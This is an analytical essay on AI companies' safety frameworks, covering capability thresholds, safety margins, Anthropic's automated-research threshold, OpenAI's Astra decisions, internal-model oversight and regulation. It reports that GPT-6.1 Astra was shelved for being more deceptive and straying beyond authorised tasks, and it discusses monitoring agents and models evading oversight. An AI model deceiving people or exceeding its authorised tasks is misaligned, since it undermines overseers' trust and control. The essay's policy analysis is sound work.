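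OpenAI's framework has no fixed interval. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a growing set of automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, backed by slower expert examinations. Google DeepMind (2025) relies on early-warning tests and says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. These are sensible ways to leave a margin, but without a number outsiders can't judge whether the margin is large enough for a jump in capability.

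### Two thresholds at once

A large enough jump could take a model past two thresholds between tests. Anthropic's policy has no special rule for this, so the model would need the safeguards for both, and it would be difficult to have them ready. In 2023 the company promised to define each level of danger before its models reached the one below. It dropped this promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in grouped levels. That argument is fair, but the promise had forced the company to think one level ahead.

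Anthropic warns in its policy that AI that automates AI research could speed up progress so much that all the other threats the policy lists develop very quickly. This is a reason to expect several thresholds to be crossed close together.

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds in each category, High and Critical. A model below High needs no special protection during development, but a model at Critical needs it from the start. If a model jumped from below High to Critical, the company would discover that it had been training the model without the required security. The framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards for the Critical level. Google DeepMind's tracked levels have a similar weakness, since they give early warning only if a model spends some time between the tracked level and the critical one.

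### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is about the speed of progress as well as the ability of a single model. The company counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts it as met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

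1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
2. The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily meet the threshold. Anthropic made clear in July 2026 that a fast but constant pace would not meet it either. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this has been hard to define.

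Anthropic changed its account of where it stood twice in about two weeks as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filings. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened to it before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

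The day before, Anthropic had published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. That judgment is compatible with the other statement, which was about a trend rather than a single model.

Anthropic may have been past the threshold for months. Its public risk report in August had put the acceleration at less than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that the unredacted figures implied a factor of 1.97, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. In a November comment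 that Zvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that it looked as if the threshold had been crossed.

Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate of about 1.9 was very uncertain, so a company that waited for proof of a doubling might not get it for months. Benchmark scores also lag, because they measure models that past research produced. Anthropic gives itself a margin by acting on what it expects. But it did not name the future models in its filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts, so outsiders can check that Anthropic made the decision but not whether it was early or late.

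Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop development. It plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for threats, to pursue ambitious security projects, and to test its models' alignment more systematically. It has also promised at least one outside review of any risk report that covers AI this capable and leaves out important information. It would delay development only in certain cases, such as when it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model. The delay would last until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained.

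Anthropic has nevertheless postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. At 28.8 points a year, six weeks of progress amounts to about 3.3 points, roughly the size of the smaller jump in the worked case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company told investors AI could speed up its model development beyond the pace at which it can build and test safeguards.

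The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* reports that the company is also trying out a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model may help with research on more powerful ones. Safety research is exempt. Two weeks is short, but it gives testers a chance to find a jump in capability before the model helps develop more powerful ones.

### OpenAI's two decisions about Astra

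In August 2026 OpenAI came close to the situation that a margin should prevent. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in a forthcoming model, Astra, and that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

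OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training, so that staff could interrupt dangerous actions. The response was prompt, and acting when a danger cannot be ruled out provides some safety margin. But the warning came after the model existed, and the pause shows that some people had already been using it without the protection that the company now thought necessary.

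Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

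OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, so the case provides little evidence about whether capability thresholds work, but it does show that OpenAI was willing to give up a release close to the planned date. It also suggests that a framework has to allow for another kind of jump, because a new version can become less trustworthy even if its abilities rise only slightly. A capability index would not show that change, however large the margin.

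### Models that nobody outside has seen

Tests before release come too late for some risks, because companies use their best models internally first. The Indian Express reports that METR examined three internal models at Anthropic, the first of which finished training in July and the last in September or October. None was public when METR's findings appeared on 5 November.

The US government's early access to AI models is tied to their release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare, a legal publication, described an analysis in October that called the result a licensing system in practice. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced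 models for almost three weeks. Thirty days may be enough to find a dangerous ability before the public gets the model. But if a company used a model internally for three months before release, officials would see it only after two months of that use.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state, normally every three months. The act does not require them to forecast when a model will reach a threshold.

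The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far, and to explain the assumptions behind the estimate. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for improvements after a test and for errors in the test. The code therefore requires something close to the condition *gT* + *J*, but lets developers choose the numbers. It also asks for lighter tests at set points during development, which could catch a jump before a model is finished.

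Companies' rules for internal models vary. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. At the faster rate in the worked case, its models would gain 2.4 points in that time. Its regular risk reports must also cover any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. OpenAI's framework covers agents that it uses only internally if they substantially advance what its AI can do. Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews in 2025 to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

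*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports an objection from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the separate framework the company wrote to comply with the law contains nothing binding on internal use. It also reports Amodei's reply, which lists sacrifices such as supporting California's law and delaying Mythos. These are evidence of good intentions, but they don't create a binding rule on internal use. Amodei has since proposed a law that would require safety assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and would let regulators block either step.

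### Do companies move the line?

A safety margin is useful only if the threshold stays fixed. Critics say that companies rewrite their thresholds as their models approach them, and Anthropic has done this several times.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its third level of protection. It had promised in 2023 to define the fourth level, including tests for warning signs, before it reached the third, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not fully done so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and Anthropic later pointed out that it had defined the abilities that would require the fourth level, though not the warning signs. Eight days before the release, it had also narrowed the third level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the main danger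 at that level was users getting around the safeguards, not theft by employees.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but said that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, judged the new version to be a plan of action and not a set of commitments. Anthropic then revised its definition of accelerated progress in April and again in July.

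OpenAI has made similar changes. OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous abilities in its first framework, then removed the category in 2025 because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that reason unconvincing. OpenAI has since covered the subject again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements and which includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and did not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

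The developers' main reply is that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, adds that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments, although people could easily get the impression that it had bound itself.

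They also reply that early thresholds were poor guesses. The sixfold buffer is a good example, since nobody could measure it and keeping it would have protected no one. Some revisions have made the rules stricter, as with Google DeepMind's tracked levels. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's thresholds and how little the company promises about the quality of its safeguards, but considers the 2025 version much better on the risk of misaligned models in internal use.

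The events of November 2026 count against the harshest version of the charge, that Anthropic would keep its threshold just out of reach. The company could have revised the definition once more, but it declared the threshold met while trying to sell shares. By then, though, it had dropped the requirement to pause when the threshold was met, and the required response is the part of the rule that matters most if capability jumps. A company that suddenly passes a threshold has little time to decide and a lot of money at stake, and a rule it can rewrite gives it the least protection at that moment.

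Outside rules only slightly limit a developer's freedom to change its safety thresholds. California lets a developer weaken its published framework but requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Even that requirement may not apply to changes in Anthropic's best-known thresholds, because they are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic keeps separate from its legal framework.
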